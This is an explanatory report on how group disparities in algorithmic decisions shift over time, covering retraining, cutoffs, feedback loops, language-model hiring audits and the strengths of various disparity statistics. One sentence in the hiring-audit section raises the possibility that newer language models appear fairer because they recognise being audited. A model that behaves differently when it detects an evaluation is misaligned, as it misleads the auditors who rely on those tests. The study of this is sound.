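Moving a cutoff changes the disparity even if everyone's score stays the same. Suppose scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, and group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. A cutoff at group A's average selects 50% of group A and 42% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.84. If the employer has fewer vacancies and raises the cutoff by one standard deviation, it selects 15.9% and 11.5%, and the ratio falls to 0.73. The gap in percentage points shrinks from about 8 to about 4, so the disparity gets worse by one reasonable measure and better by another.

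Lenders move their cutoffs for ordinary business reasons. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Lydia Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a bank that lends whenever it expects a profit. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it should lend only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If a default costs ten times as much, the required chance rises to 91%. A change in recovery rates or interest margins can therefore change who gets credit even if the model stays the same.

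Organisations also add rules on top of a model's output. In 2020 the Cook County assessor reduced its estimates of home values to allow for the pandemic, with larger reductions in neighbourhoods where it estimated larger rises in unemployment. In the southern suburbs, the reductions for houses and condominiums ranged from 8.0% to 12.2%. Homeowners in Chicago neighbourhoods with large Black and Hispanic populations had been paying tax on a higher share of their homes' market value, and this difference shrank sharply that year. Liu thinks the adjustment was probably the reason. Monitoring only the model's output before the adjustment would have missed the change.

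### Retraining and vendors' updates

A model update can itself widen or narrow a disparity. In 2021, the Cook County assessor introduced a new model in Chicago to replace simpler formulas that had overvalued cheap homes. Before the change, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an assessment ratio about 26% lower, and afterwards the gap was about 14%. The office then used the same algorithm in the northern and southern suburbs, without a similar gain. In the north, the old values had already been fairly accurate. In the south, market changes had reduced the problem before the model was introduced, then worked against the model's effect afterwards. Liu had only three regions to compare, which limits statistical precision, but a company that tested an update in one market before rolling it out everywhere could easily be misled about its effect elsewhere.

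A model may change before outside auditors finish examining it. Upstart, an online lender, agreed with two civil rights and consumer groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its credit model. By its third report, in September 2022, the firm had identified what would probably have been a workable alternative with less disparity. But Upstart had already updated its model, so the firm recommended applying the same method to the new version instead of adopting the alternative. Upstart also had a "no-action letter" from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, which gave it special regulatory status. The CFPB wanted time to review changes to the model, and Upstart asked it to end the arrangement so it could make them without review.

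Employers that screen people with a general-purpose language model have even less control, because the vendor decides when the model changes. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) audited models that screen startups, repeating the same audit three times over 13 months with 248,400 requests in all. A model with the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. The successors to retired models had the same bias, but its size and form had changed. An employer that records only the model's name could not have traced the change that happened under the same name, and Facchini recommends recording a version with every response.

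*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent comparison across versions, tested 14 language models on pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real US job postings. The candidates in each pair were identical except for names typical of Black or white Americans, and each model decided whether each candidate should get a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no clear gap or favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. The gap between men and women also reversed, from 1.92 points in favour of men in GPT-3.5-turbo to as much as 5.80 points in favour of women in a later model.

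An employer that moved through OpenAI's models in order would have gone from a white advantage of 2.12 points with GPT-3.5-turbo to a Black advantage of 0.61 points with GPT-4o-mini, and then to no clear gap with GPT-5.4-mini. This is limited evidence of a trend across generations, because the pattern depends on a single model from 2023. Two of Meta's models, released four months apart in 2024, differed by almost 3 points, more than the change between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. The evidence that switching models can change a disparity is stronger than the evidence for any trend in its direction. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) compared 12 versions from four model families and found that they became steadily better at matching candidates to jobs while implicit biases persisted, so a better score on the task does not guarantee a smaller gap.

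Some of these differences may come from the audits. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The models nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and their preference for the candidate listed first was as large as any demographic difference. The study used about 8,000 requests per model, spread over three fields, so it could have missed gaps of a point or two. Gao and colleagues needed 48,048 answers per model to measure gaps of that kind. The results still give a good reason to keep the prompt and the order of candidates fixed when comparing versions. They also raise the possibility that a newer model looks fairer because it is better at recognising an audit.

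### How people use the recommendation

A recommendation affects an applicant only when somebody acts on it. Suppose a model recommends 50% of the applicants in groups A and B, and recruiters initially interview everyone it recommends. A year later, they interview 90% of the recommended applicants in group A and 70% of those in group B. The interview rates for all applicants are now 45% and 35%, a ratio of 0.78, although the recommendation rates in the model's log are still equal.

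Liu recounts two studies of how people use algorithms. Zhang and colleagues found that Airbnb's pricing algorithm narrowed the revenue gap between the white and Black hosts who used it, but the gap between all white and Black hosts widened because Black hosts were less likely to adopt it. Use can also change after launch. Troncoso and colleagues found that home sellers changed how they used Zillow's price estimates after the company's algorithm visibly failed to anticipate a turn in the market. That study did not measure a gap between groups, but recruiters or loan officers who lose faith in a score could start overriding it, perhaps more often for some groups than for others.

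### Feedback from the model's own decisions

A lending decision can change the data that later models use. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes several ways this can happen. Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score, and defaulting lowers it. A borrower the model rates as risky may get a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. The lender also sees repayment outcomes only for the loans it makes, so its decisions determine what data the next version of the model will have.

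Liu and colleagues built a model of the first route that covers a single round of lending. Write ρ for a borrower's chance of repaying. In their main simulation a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's credit score and a default removes 150, so the expected change is

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan is expected to raise a borrower's score if ρ, their chance of repaying, is above two-thirds. Someone with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average from getting a loan, and someone with a 60% chance loses 15. The change in a group's average score is the share of the group at each score level, times the share of those people who get a loan, times their expected change, summed over all levels.

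The bank can then maximise profit under one of three policies. It can lend without constraint, lend to both groups at the same rate, or lend at the same rate to the people in each group who would repay. The unconstrained bank never lowers a group's average score, as long as it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to benefit from a loan. In the simulation where a default loses the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends to people with more than an 80% chance of repaying, and borrowers benefit if their chance is above 67%. Equal lending rates can lead the bank to lend to people below 67%. If the disadvantaged group is small, the bank gives up the least profit by raising that group's rate a long way rather than lowering the large group's, and the extra loans then go to people who will probably be worse off.

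Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, equal lending rates lowered the Black group's average score, while the other two policies did not. When a default lost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it, because the bank was already lending so cautiously. An impact ratio would not have revealed the harm in the first case. Equal lending rates keep the ratio at exactly 1.0 even as the group's scores fall, and those scores determine who qualifies in the next round.

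The conclusion that equalising can backfire depends on the model's assumptions. The scores are real, but the gains and losses of 75 and 150 points are assumed. The basic model also assumes that a refusal does not harm the applicant. A person who can't borrow may lose a car or a business, and Liu and colleagues note that their equations can include such harms. If the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, it initially lends that group too little, and the constraints are more likely to help. Without constraints, a group with many wrongly refused applicants misses gains that the other group receives, so the gap between them can grow even as both improve. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, treats the lending model as an early example.

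Predictive policing is a clear example of past decisions shaping the data a model learns from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) analyses software that uses recorded crime to decide where to send officers. Officers record the crimes they come across, and those records go back into the software. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same true crime rate, but one starts with a few more recorded incidents. If the software sends the patrol there, only that neighbourhood's record grows, and the patrol returns the next day. The paper proves that this loop can keep reinforcing itself regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes reported by residents weaken the effect but can't eliminate it. The paper also shows that changing the records before they enter the software allows it to learn the true rates.

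In lending and hiring, the same problem appears as missing outcomes. If a model wrongly places some type of applicant below the cutoff, the lender never lends to them and never sees them repay, so retraining has no data to correct the mistake. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeatedly retraining a model only on accepted people can leave it arbitrarily far from the model that complete data would produce, even if the decisions don't affect anyone's behavior. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) studied 311,200 loan applications, 44% of which the lender had approved. Training only on the approved loans would have left out applicants from poorer backgrounds who could have repaid.

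Feedback of this kind has caused harm in a public service. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities used a fraud detection system that adjusted itself from experience, without meaningful human oversight. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a "discriminatory loop" in which the system flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. Some families could no longer pay their rent or mortgage and lost their homes. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, and its account doesn't separate the effect of self-adjustment from that of the original design, which already linked nationality to risk.

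### Surgical risk models from 2013 to 2023

Davis and colleagues tracked gaps between groups for longer than anyone else has in medicine, and also tested how routine model maintenance affects those gaps. Their data covered 1,739,666 operations on about 1.04 million patients. They built models to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia from the 172,345 operations in 2013, without using race as an input, and tested them on the other 1,567,321. Each model labelled a patient as high risk if the predicted chance passed a cutoff of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission or 3.7% for pneumonia.

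The models were more accurate for women at the start, but they detected a smaller share of women's complications than of men's. Most patients have no complication, so accuracy mainly reflects how often a model correctly labels healthy patients as low risk. The readmission model's detection rate for complications was 14 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the pneumonia model's was 18 points lower, though the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 1 to 34 points. The pneumonia model also started out 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients than for white patients. Its accuracy then fell faster for Black patients and the gap grew, which implies that it became less accurate for them than for white patients, by more than the original 1.3 points.

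Davis and colleagues ran a second copy of each model with automatic maintenance. Software monitored how well predictions matched outcomes across the whole patient population and raised an alert when the match worsened. It then selected the mildest option that worked: leaving the model alone, shifting all the predictions up or down, stretching or compressing them, or adjusting them along a curve. Over the decade, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the readmission model six times and the pneumonia model four times.

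| Gap | Without recalibration | With recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white patients, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | Both groups improved, but the gap remained |
| Black and white patients, accuracy, readmission | Stable | Stable |
| Black and white patients, calibration, all three models | Generally stable | Generally stable |
| Women and men, accuracy, readmission | Widened | Returned almost to its first size |
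| Women and men, accuracy, death | Widened | Widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy, pneumonia | Widened | No detectable effect |
| Women and men, calibration, pneumonia | Narrowed | Stable, and larger in later years than without recalibration |

Maintenance improved overall performance more than it reduced the gaps between groups. It kept the death and pneumonia models' calibration steady but didn't restore their accuracy, while it restored both for the readmission model. Its effect on fairness depended on the model and the measure. Without recalibration, the pneumonia model's calibration gap narrowed only because its predictions got worse for men. Recalibration corrected those predictions, which kept the gap from narrowing. This made the model better calibrated, but a monitor that tracked only the calibration gap would have counted it as a failure.

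This is partly because the cohort had 1,580,989 operations on men and 158,677 on women, so a correction fitted to everyone mostly reflects the men's data. If predictions are too high for men and about right for women, lowering them all corrects the predictions for men but makes those for women too low. Recalibration can also move people across a fixed cutoff. The readmission model flagged a smaller share of actual readmissions after its updates than it had at the start, as would be expected if the software lowered predictions as readmissions became rarer.

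Davis and colleagues tested many combinations of model, group and measure. Because the study was exploratory, they didn't correct for multiple comparisons, but they used a stricter significance threshold of 0.01 to reduce chance findings. Estimates for women were imprecise because the study included few of them. The comparison by race covers only Black and white patients, because the quarterly numbers for other groups were too small. The study doesn't identify which change in patients, treatment or records caused any particular gap to change. It shows convincingly that gaps can widen, narrow or stay the same in the same hospitals over the same years, and that population-wide updates don't reliably fix them. Estimating how often each pattern occurs would require studying many more systems.

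### How little of the evidence comes from live decisions

Very little of this research follows decisions that a deployed model influenced. Davis and colleagues used real patients and outcomes, but they built their models for the study, patterning them on a widely used surgical risk calculator. No surgeon acted on the predictions. The audits of language models used invented applicants. Other work on long-term effects simulates the world as well as the model. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), for example, generates many possible histories of a system to find which design choices lead to unfairness later. Simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how common it is.

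The evidence is thinnest in hiring, where the studies of change over time compare versions of language models on test candidates instead of following one employer's decisions. A vendor with several years of decision logs could run such a study, but plaintiffs might use the results against it or its customers.

Cook County's property assessments are the best-documented live case, because they set real tax bills and can be checked independently against later sale prices. Even there, researchers can check only the homes that sell, and they compare neighbourhoods and price levels rather than individual owners.

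In credit, the Upstart reports cover several versions of one live model. Relman Colfax, the monitor, found statistically and practically significant gaps in approval between Black and white applicants in November 2021, and again in a later version in September 2022. The firm did not adjust the figures for creditworthiness, and it stressed that they did not by themselves show a violation of fair lending law. According to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), the monitor still reported approval disparities when its work ended in an impasse in March 2024. The gap therefore persisted across updates, though the reports were designed to identify fairer alternatives at each stage, not to measure a trend.

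Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model for detecting welfare fraud, on live applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, the system used 15 data points to flag applications for an employee to investigate, and the city had analysed its bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality. The city had found bias in early tests and revised the model. The Pulitzer Center reports that some biases nevertheless appeared in the live pilot, including one against women, and that the city abandoned the system. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent eight months running their own tests on the model and on the real outcomes of people it had flagged. Because of data protection law, the city ran the tests that needed those outcomes on its own computers and returned only totals.

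## What each disparity statistic detects and misses

Even with a complete decision log, the problems an operator can detect depend on which disparity statistic they compute. A hiring model can start rejecting many more of one group's good applicants without any change in its impact ratio. It can also breach the four-fifths rule while its error rates stay the same.

### The statistics and the data they need

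| Statistic | What it compares between groups | Data needed besides group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | Selection rates, by division | Decisions |
| Difference in selection rates | Selection rates, by subtraction | Decisions |
| Odds ratio | Odds of selection, by division | Decisions |
| Gaps in true and false positive rates | Shares selected among people with the outcome and among people without it | Decisions, and outcomes for everyone, including people the model rejected |
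| Gap in precision | Share of selected people who have the outcome | Decisions, and outcomes for the people selected |
| Gap in calibration | Outcome rates among people with the same score | Scores, and outcomes at each score level |
| Quantile measure | Scores of people at the same rank within their group | Scores |

Employers don't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, so they can usually measure precision but often can't measure true positive rates. The impact ratio is appealing largely because it needs no true outcomes. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), which concerns audits under a New York City law, accepts the ratio as a practical choice for this reason, but warns that equal ratios don't show that a system judges qualifications accurately.

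The odds of selection are the selection rate divided by the rejection rate, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. Pass rates of 98% and 92% have the same impact ratio as 50% and 47%, about 0.94, but their odds ratios are 0.23 and 0.89. Counting rejections instead of selections only inverts the odds ratio, so it reveals a large gap in rejection rates even when both pass rates are high. The drawback is that people misread an odds ratio of 0.23 to mean that the lower group is about a quarter as likely to pass, when here it is 94% as likely. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of how ChatGPT scores job applicants, estimated the odds of an interview invitation at every possible cutoff and converted the results into ratios of probabilities, which are easier to read.

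### Two changes with opposite effects

The formula that linked the hiring screen's selection rate to its base rate comes from counting the selected people in two parts. Of n applicants with base rate b, b × n have the outcome, and the model selects a share of them equal to its true positive rate (TPR). It selects a share of the other (1 − b) × n equal to its false positive rate (FPR). Adding the two and dividing by n gives

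selection rate = TPR × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate)

This holds for any model and any data. Precision is the first part as a share of the whole:

precision = TPR × base rate / selection rate

Suppose groups A and B both start with a TPR of 0.8, an FPR of 0.2 and a base rate of 0.5. Group A stays the same, and group B changes in one of two ways.

| Group B | At the start | Base rate falls | Errors rise |
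|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Odds ratio | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

When group B's base rate falls, the impact ratio drops to 0.76, as it did for the hiring screen. When the model's errors on group B rise, the true and false positive rates each move 20 points away from group A's, but the impact ratio stays at 1. Of 1,000 applicants in group B, the model used to select 400 good candidates and 100 others. It now selects 300 and 200, so 100 good candidates lose their interviews to weaker ones from the same group. Statistics based on selection rates cannot detect this change at any sample size, because the model still selects 500 applicants from the group.

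Precision falls to nearly the same value in both cases, so an operator can't determine which change has happened from precision alone, but can by also checking selection rates.

### What stays the same when base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan's general result covers the case in which the base rate falls. It assumes that, within each group, the inputs of people with each outcome keep their distribution, and that the model and its cutoffs stay fixed, though the cutoffs may differ between groups. Because a score depends only on the inputs, the scores of people with a given outcome keep their distribution too. Any statistic computed separately for each outcome within a group, such as the true or false positive rate at any cutoff, therefore does not change.

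Selection rates move in a straight line with the base rate, as the hiring example showed, but precision moves along a curve, which is easier to follow in odds:

odds of the outcome among those selected = odds of the outcome in the group × TPR / FPR

In the example, the odds in group B fall from 1 to 0.43, so the odds among those selected fall from 4 to 1.71, which lowers precision from 80% to 63%. Two groups that start with equal precision stay equal only if their odds change by the same factor. The change in odds also worsens calibration. If the score was accurate for group B at the start, a score of 50% now corresponds to a 30% chance.

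In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap in error rates stayed near 0.03 as base rates shifted, while the gap in selection rates rose from almost zero to more than 0.2. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found the same pattern with models they had trained to treat groups alike within each outcome. As they widened the difference in base rates, the error gap fell from 0.05 to 0.03, the selection gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32, and calibration worsened. These experiments changed how common the outcome was while holding the inputs within each outcome fixed, which made the main assumption true by construction. They therefore confirm the algebra but don't show that real shifts meet that assumption.

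A fall in the base rate can also change the error rates and leave precision the same. The earlier model selects everyone with a certificate, and 60% of certificate holders and 20% of other applicants would do well. If the share of group B holding a certificate falls from a half to a quarter, the group's base rate falls from 40% to 30%, its TPR from 75% to 50%, and its FPR from 33% to 14%, while precision stays at 60%. Precision doesn't change because certificate holders are as likely to do well as before. The TPR falls because a smaller share of the applicants who would do well now hold a certificate.

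Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, analyse shifts of this second kind. They model scores that measure each person's risk accurately, with one fixed cutoff for everybody. Both the false positive rate and precision then rise with a group's base rate, and the false positive rate is especially sensitive. (Precision stayed fixed in the certificate example only because the model had just two score levels.)

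The kind of shift to expect depends partly on whether the outcome causes the inputs or the inputs cause the outcome. A disease causes symptoms, so the symptoms of sick patients may look the same even as the disease spreads. For tasks like this, in which the outcome causes the inputs, *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (2022) proves that, under its assumptions, a model whose predictions don't depend on group once the outcome is known has the same expected error across a family of shifted populations. Fewer guarantees are available when the inputs cause the outcome. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) identified no method with formal fairness guarantees for such tasks when only the frequency of the outcome shifts. Training and experience are more causes of good work than effects of it, so assuming stable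 error rates is riskier in hiring than in diagnosis.

### Why the gaps can't all stay at zero

The formula for precision can be rearranged to give the false positive rate:

FPR = TPR × base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − precision) / precision

If a model has a true positive rate and precision of 80% in both groups, its false positive rate must be 20% for group A, whose base rate is 50%, and 8.6% for group B, whose base rate is 30%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits this relationship to Chouldechova's 2017 work and illustrates it with a perfectly calibrated score for groups with the same two base rates. At every shared cutoff, the group with the higher base rate has a higher false positive rate and a lower rate of missed cases. Lowering the cutoff to 0.30 for the group with the lower base rate makes both false positive rates 26.9%, but people with the same score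 can then get different decisions depending on their group.

An operator who sets tight limits on the gaps in selection rates, error rates and precision simultaneously will therefore get an alert whenever the groups' base rates diverge, whatever the model does. In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, resetting each group's cutoff to close only the selection gap cut that gap from 0.106 to 0.020, but widened the error gap from 0.029 to about 0.15 and the precision gap from 0.144 to about 0.23.

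The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and its developers replied that its predictions were equally likely to be right for both groups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* would settle such disputes according to how the score is used. Missed cases may matter most when a positive result only triggers a second look, while false positives matter more when they put someone in jail. If a doctor reads the score and applies one cutoff, calibration matters most.

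Equal precision and good calibration do not rule out discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores applicants only by postcode, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants within a postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes a similar problem with precision in police searches, where precision is the share of searches that find something. It constructs two situations with identical search and success rates. The usual tests suggest discrimination against the same group of drivers in both, but in one situation the police actually search the other group at a lower threshold, a 25% chance of guilt instead of 30%.

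A trend in the calibration gap can also be misleading. Davis and colleagues found that the calibration gap between men and women narrowed while the accuracy gap widened.

### Moving the cutoff

As an earlier example showed, raising the cutoff can narrow the difference in selection rates while lowering the impact ratio. Whether the difference narrows depends on the starting cutoff. Suppose scores in both groups again follow a bell curve with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.3 standard deviations below group A's.

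| Cutoff, relative to group A's average | A selected | B selected | Impact ratio | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 standard deviations below | 93.3% | 88.5% | 0.95 | 4.8 points | 0.55 |
| At the average | 50.0% | 38.2% | 0.76 | 11.8 points | 0.62 |
| 1.5 standard deviations above | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.54 | 3.1 points | 0.52 |

The scores are the same in every row. As the employer becomes more selective, the impact ratio falls steadily, while the difference in selection rates grows and then shrinks. If a company raised its cutoff from group A's average to 1.5 standard deviations above it, the difference in selection rates would fall by almost three-quarters, but adverse impact under the four-fifths rule would become much worse. The odds ratio changes least, so it is the best of the three for comparing periods with different cutoffs, though it also varies.

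An audit can set its own cutoff instead of using the employer's, but the resulting ratio may not match the employer's actual decisions. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to *Local Law 144* (2023), an analysis of the rules for tools that output a score, a first draft required auditors to compare the groups' mean scores, and a later version required them to compare the share of each group above the sample median. With the bell curves above and groups of equal size, the ratio at the median is 0.79. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 1.5 standard deviations above group A's average, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is 0.54.

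### Comparing whole score distributions

Some researchers propose dropping the cutoff and comparing every score. Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022), in *FairCanary*, describe a monitoring system built on this idea. Their statistic, Quantile Demographic Disparity, sorts each group by score and cuts it into the same number of equal-sized bins. It then subtracts one group's mean score from the other's, bin by bin:

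QDD in bin b = mean score of group A in bin b − mean score of group B in bin b

Suppose three people in group A score 40, 50 and 60, and three in group B score 30, 50 and 70. The groups have the same mean, so QDD with a single bin is zero. With three bins, the values are 10, 0 and −10, which shows that group B does worse at the bottom and better at the top. An employer with a cutoff of 35 would reject only the person in group B who scored 30, and one with a cutoff of 65 would select only the person in group B who scored 70.

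*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* (Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann, 2023) connects such measures to the ordinary selection gap. The absolute difference in selection rates, averaged over every possible cutoff, equals the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores divided by the range of the scale. The Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference in score between people at the same rank in each group. On a scale of 0 to 100, the six people above have an average selection gap of 6.7 percentage points. The difference in mean scores can never exceed the Wasserstein distance and, as here, can be zero when the distance isn't.

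FairCanary's demonstration uses a simulated model that predicts salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day, half of them women. On the second day, a data error records every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only a first degree, which lowers her predicted salary by $20,000. The QDD, computed with a single bin, falls from an average of $156 to −$8,677. (The simulation's stated settings give postgraduate degrees to 20% of people, which implies a fall of only about $4,000.) The impact ratio on the second day depends on the salary cutoff for a favourable outcome. It is 0.99 at $50,000, 0.85 at $100,000 and 0.66 at $200,000, so the four-fifths rule catches the error only at the highest cutoff, which about 3% of men reach.

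The comparison understates what the impact ratio can detect. At the $100,000 cutoff, the ratio had been 1.02 the day before, and with about 10,000 people of each sex, a fall to 0.85 is far too large to be chance. A monitor that looked for changes in the ratio would have caught the error easily. The fixed limit of 0.8 missed it because the ratio was still above 0.8. The advantage of the quantile measure is that nobody has to guess the right cutoff in advance, which matters when different customers of one vendor use different cutoffs, or when the output is a price or a salary and there is no cutoff.

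The two teams disagree about the scale. Ghosh and colleagues want the measure in the model's own units, so that doubling every score doubles the disparity. Becker and colleagues, who work at the German credit bureau SCHUFA, object that a company could hide the disparity without changing anyone's rank by stretching the parts of its scale where groups are close and squeezing the parts where they are far apart. Their standardised version replaces scores with ranks in the combined population. Dollars are the right unit for a salary prediction, since a $9,000 gap costs somebody $9,000, but ranks are the right unit for a hiring score that only puts applicants in order.

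No measure computed from scores alone can show whether a lower score is deserved. If group B's scores fall because its base rate fell, the QDD changes just as it would if a faulty input had lowered them. The QDD doesn't change if the scores stop predicting who does well but keep the same distribution. Ghosh and colleagues accept this and recommend using their measure alongside statistics that use outcome data.

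### Should a change driven by base rates raise an alert?

When the base rate falls in the worked example, the impact ratio drops to 0.76 but the model's error rates don't change. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the main argument against treating this drop as a fault. On their account, a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and applies the same cutoff to everyone, based on the costs and benefits of the decision. Differences in decisions between groups then follow from differences in risk, and in their view it is misleading to call an algorithm unfair for identifying those differences in risk accurately.

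Equalising false positive rates can require different risk cutoffs for different groups. In Broward County, Florida, police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If a 25% risk were the right point at which to detain someone, equal false positive rates would require a cutoff of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. Courts would then detain some people while releasing others who were more dangerous. Error rates can also change for reasons unrelated to how anyone is treated. If police start arresting many low-risk people from one group for minor drug offences and courts release them all before trial, the group's false positive rate falls because the calculation now includes more people who were never likely to be detained, even though the group is arguably worse off.

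The argument depends on knowing the true risk, but operators have only recorded proxies, such as arrests instead of crimes or supervisors' ratings instead of actual performance. If supervisors begin to rate one group more harshly, its measured base rate falls and the disparity seems to have an innocent explanation. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem, which they call label bias, and say it has no easy solution. Asiaee and Aryan warn practitioners not to use base-rate explanations to dismiss fairness concerns that have other sources.

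The operator may also have caused a real fall in the base rate. The employer in the hiring example chose the job boards, and a lender's past refusals can affect who is able to repay now. Under US employment law, such a fall doesn't excuse the gap at the first step either. The four-fifths provision that Watkins and Chen reproduce treats a low ratio as "evidence of adverse impact", and the reasons for the gap matter when the employer has to justify the practice.

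There is a case for an alert even under Corbett-Davies and Goel's standard. Under the conditions that keep error rates stable, the scores become inaccurate for the group whose base rate moved, so a single cutoff no longer applies a single standard of risk. But the remedy may be unwelcome. If the scores in the worked example follow bell curves, recalibrating them for group B and keeping a 50% cutoff would reduce the group's selection rate from 38% to 25%, and the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.50. Equalising selection rates would instead mean lowering group B's cutoff, and Parikh and colleagues cite a proof that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their base rates, here 20 points.

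An alert doesn't commit anyone to either remedy, so the case for raising one is much stronger than the case for correcting the gap automatically. The serious objection is that people will learn to ignore alerts if every recession sets them off. An operator with outcome data can reduce that risk by using the identity to report how much of a change comes from the base rate. In the worked example, the base rate falls by 0.2 and the true and false positive rates differ by 0.6, so their product, 0.12, accounts for all 12 points of the change.

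### Causes and the statistics that change

A change in the mix of applicants can be mistaken for a change in disparity. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that selects 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from none of the population to all of it, the overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40%, while the gap between the groups stays at 40 points. Operators therefore need the selection rate for each group, because the overall rate can change even when the model treats everyone as before.

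The table shows how each cause affects the gaps between groups when nothing else changes. "Selection" covers the impact ratio, the difference and the odds ratio, and "scores" means the quantile measure.

| Cause | Selection | TPR and FPR | Precision | Calibration | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups' shares of applicants change | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| One group's base rate changes, with the same inputs within each outcome | Changes | Same | Changes | Changes | Changes |
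| One group's mix of applicants changes, and the same facts still predict the same outcome | Changes | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same | Changes |
| The same facts predict a different outcome in one group | Same | Usually changes | Usually changes | Changes | Same |
| A faulty input lowers one group's scores | Changes, by an amount that depends on the cutoff | Usually changes | Usually changes | Changes | Changes |
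| The shared cutoff moves | Usually changes | Usually changes | Usually changes | Same | Same |
| Recruiters follow the model less often for one group | Changes only if computed from final decisions | Changes only if computed from final decisions | May change if computed from final decisions | Same | Same |

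## Which decisions to pool and which to count separately

A hiring model may screen people for dozens of jobs, in several offices, over several years. Before computing any disparity statistic, the operator has to choose which of those decisions to pool, and a poor choice can hide a disparity or create one.

### How pooling misleads

Suppose a model screens for two jobs, and each job has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B. The model selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B for one job, and the reverse for the other. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, and each gap is far too large to be due to chance (z is 6.3). But the model selects 500 of the 1,000 applicants in each group overall, so the pooled ratio is 1.

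Pooling can also create a disparity. Suppose one job selects 60% of applicants from both groups and another selects 30% from both. At launch, each group splits its applications evenly between the jobs, so both have a pooled selection rate of 45%. A year later, group A still splits its applications evenly, but group B sends 10% to the 60% job and 90% to the 30% job. Group B's pooled rate falls to 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%, and the pooled ratio falls to 0.73, although each job still selects both groups at the same rate. A significance test doesn't rule out this false alarm, because the pooled difference is statistically significant with 1,000 applicants per group (z = 5.5).

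Pooling can even reverse the direction of a gap. If group B's selection rates in the two jobs had been 62% and 32%, two points higher than group A's in each, its pooled rate would still have been only 35%, for a ratio of 0.78. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox, though many people use the name for any misleading result of pooling.

Pooling several years of decisions for one job can cause the same problem. The compliance software company Mitratech gives an example in which two groups are selected at equal rates in each of two years, but at 44% and 35% when the years are combined. DCI Consulting (2014), a firm that advises federal contractors, considers pooling reasonable when the applicants and the circumstances of selection are similar, and warns against it when applicants' qualifications or economic conditions differ.

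An operator can split a pooled gap into two parts:

pooled gap = sum over jobs of (A's rate − B's rate) × average share of applications + sum over jobs of (A's share − B's share) × average selection rate

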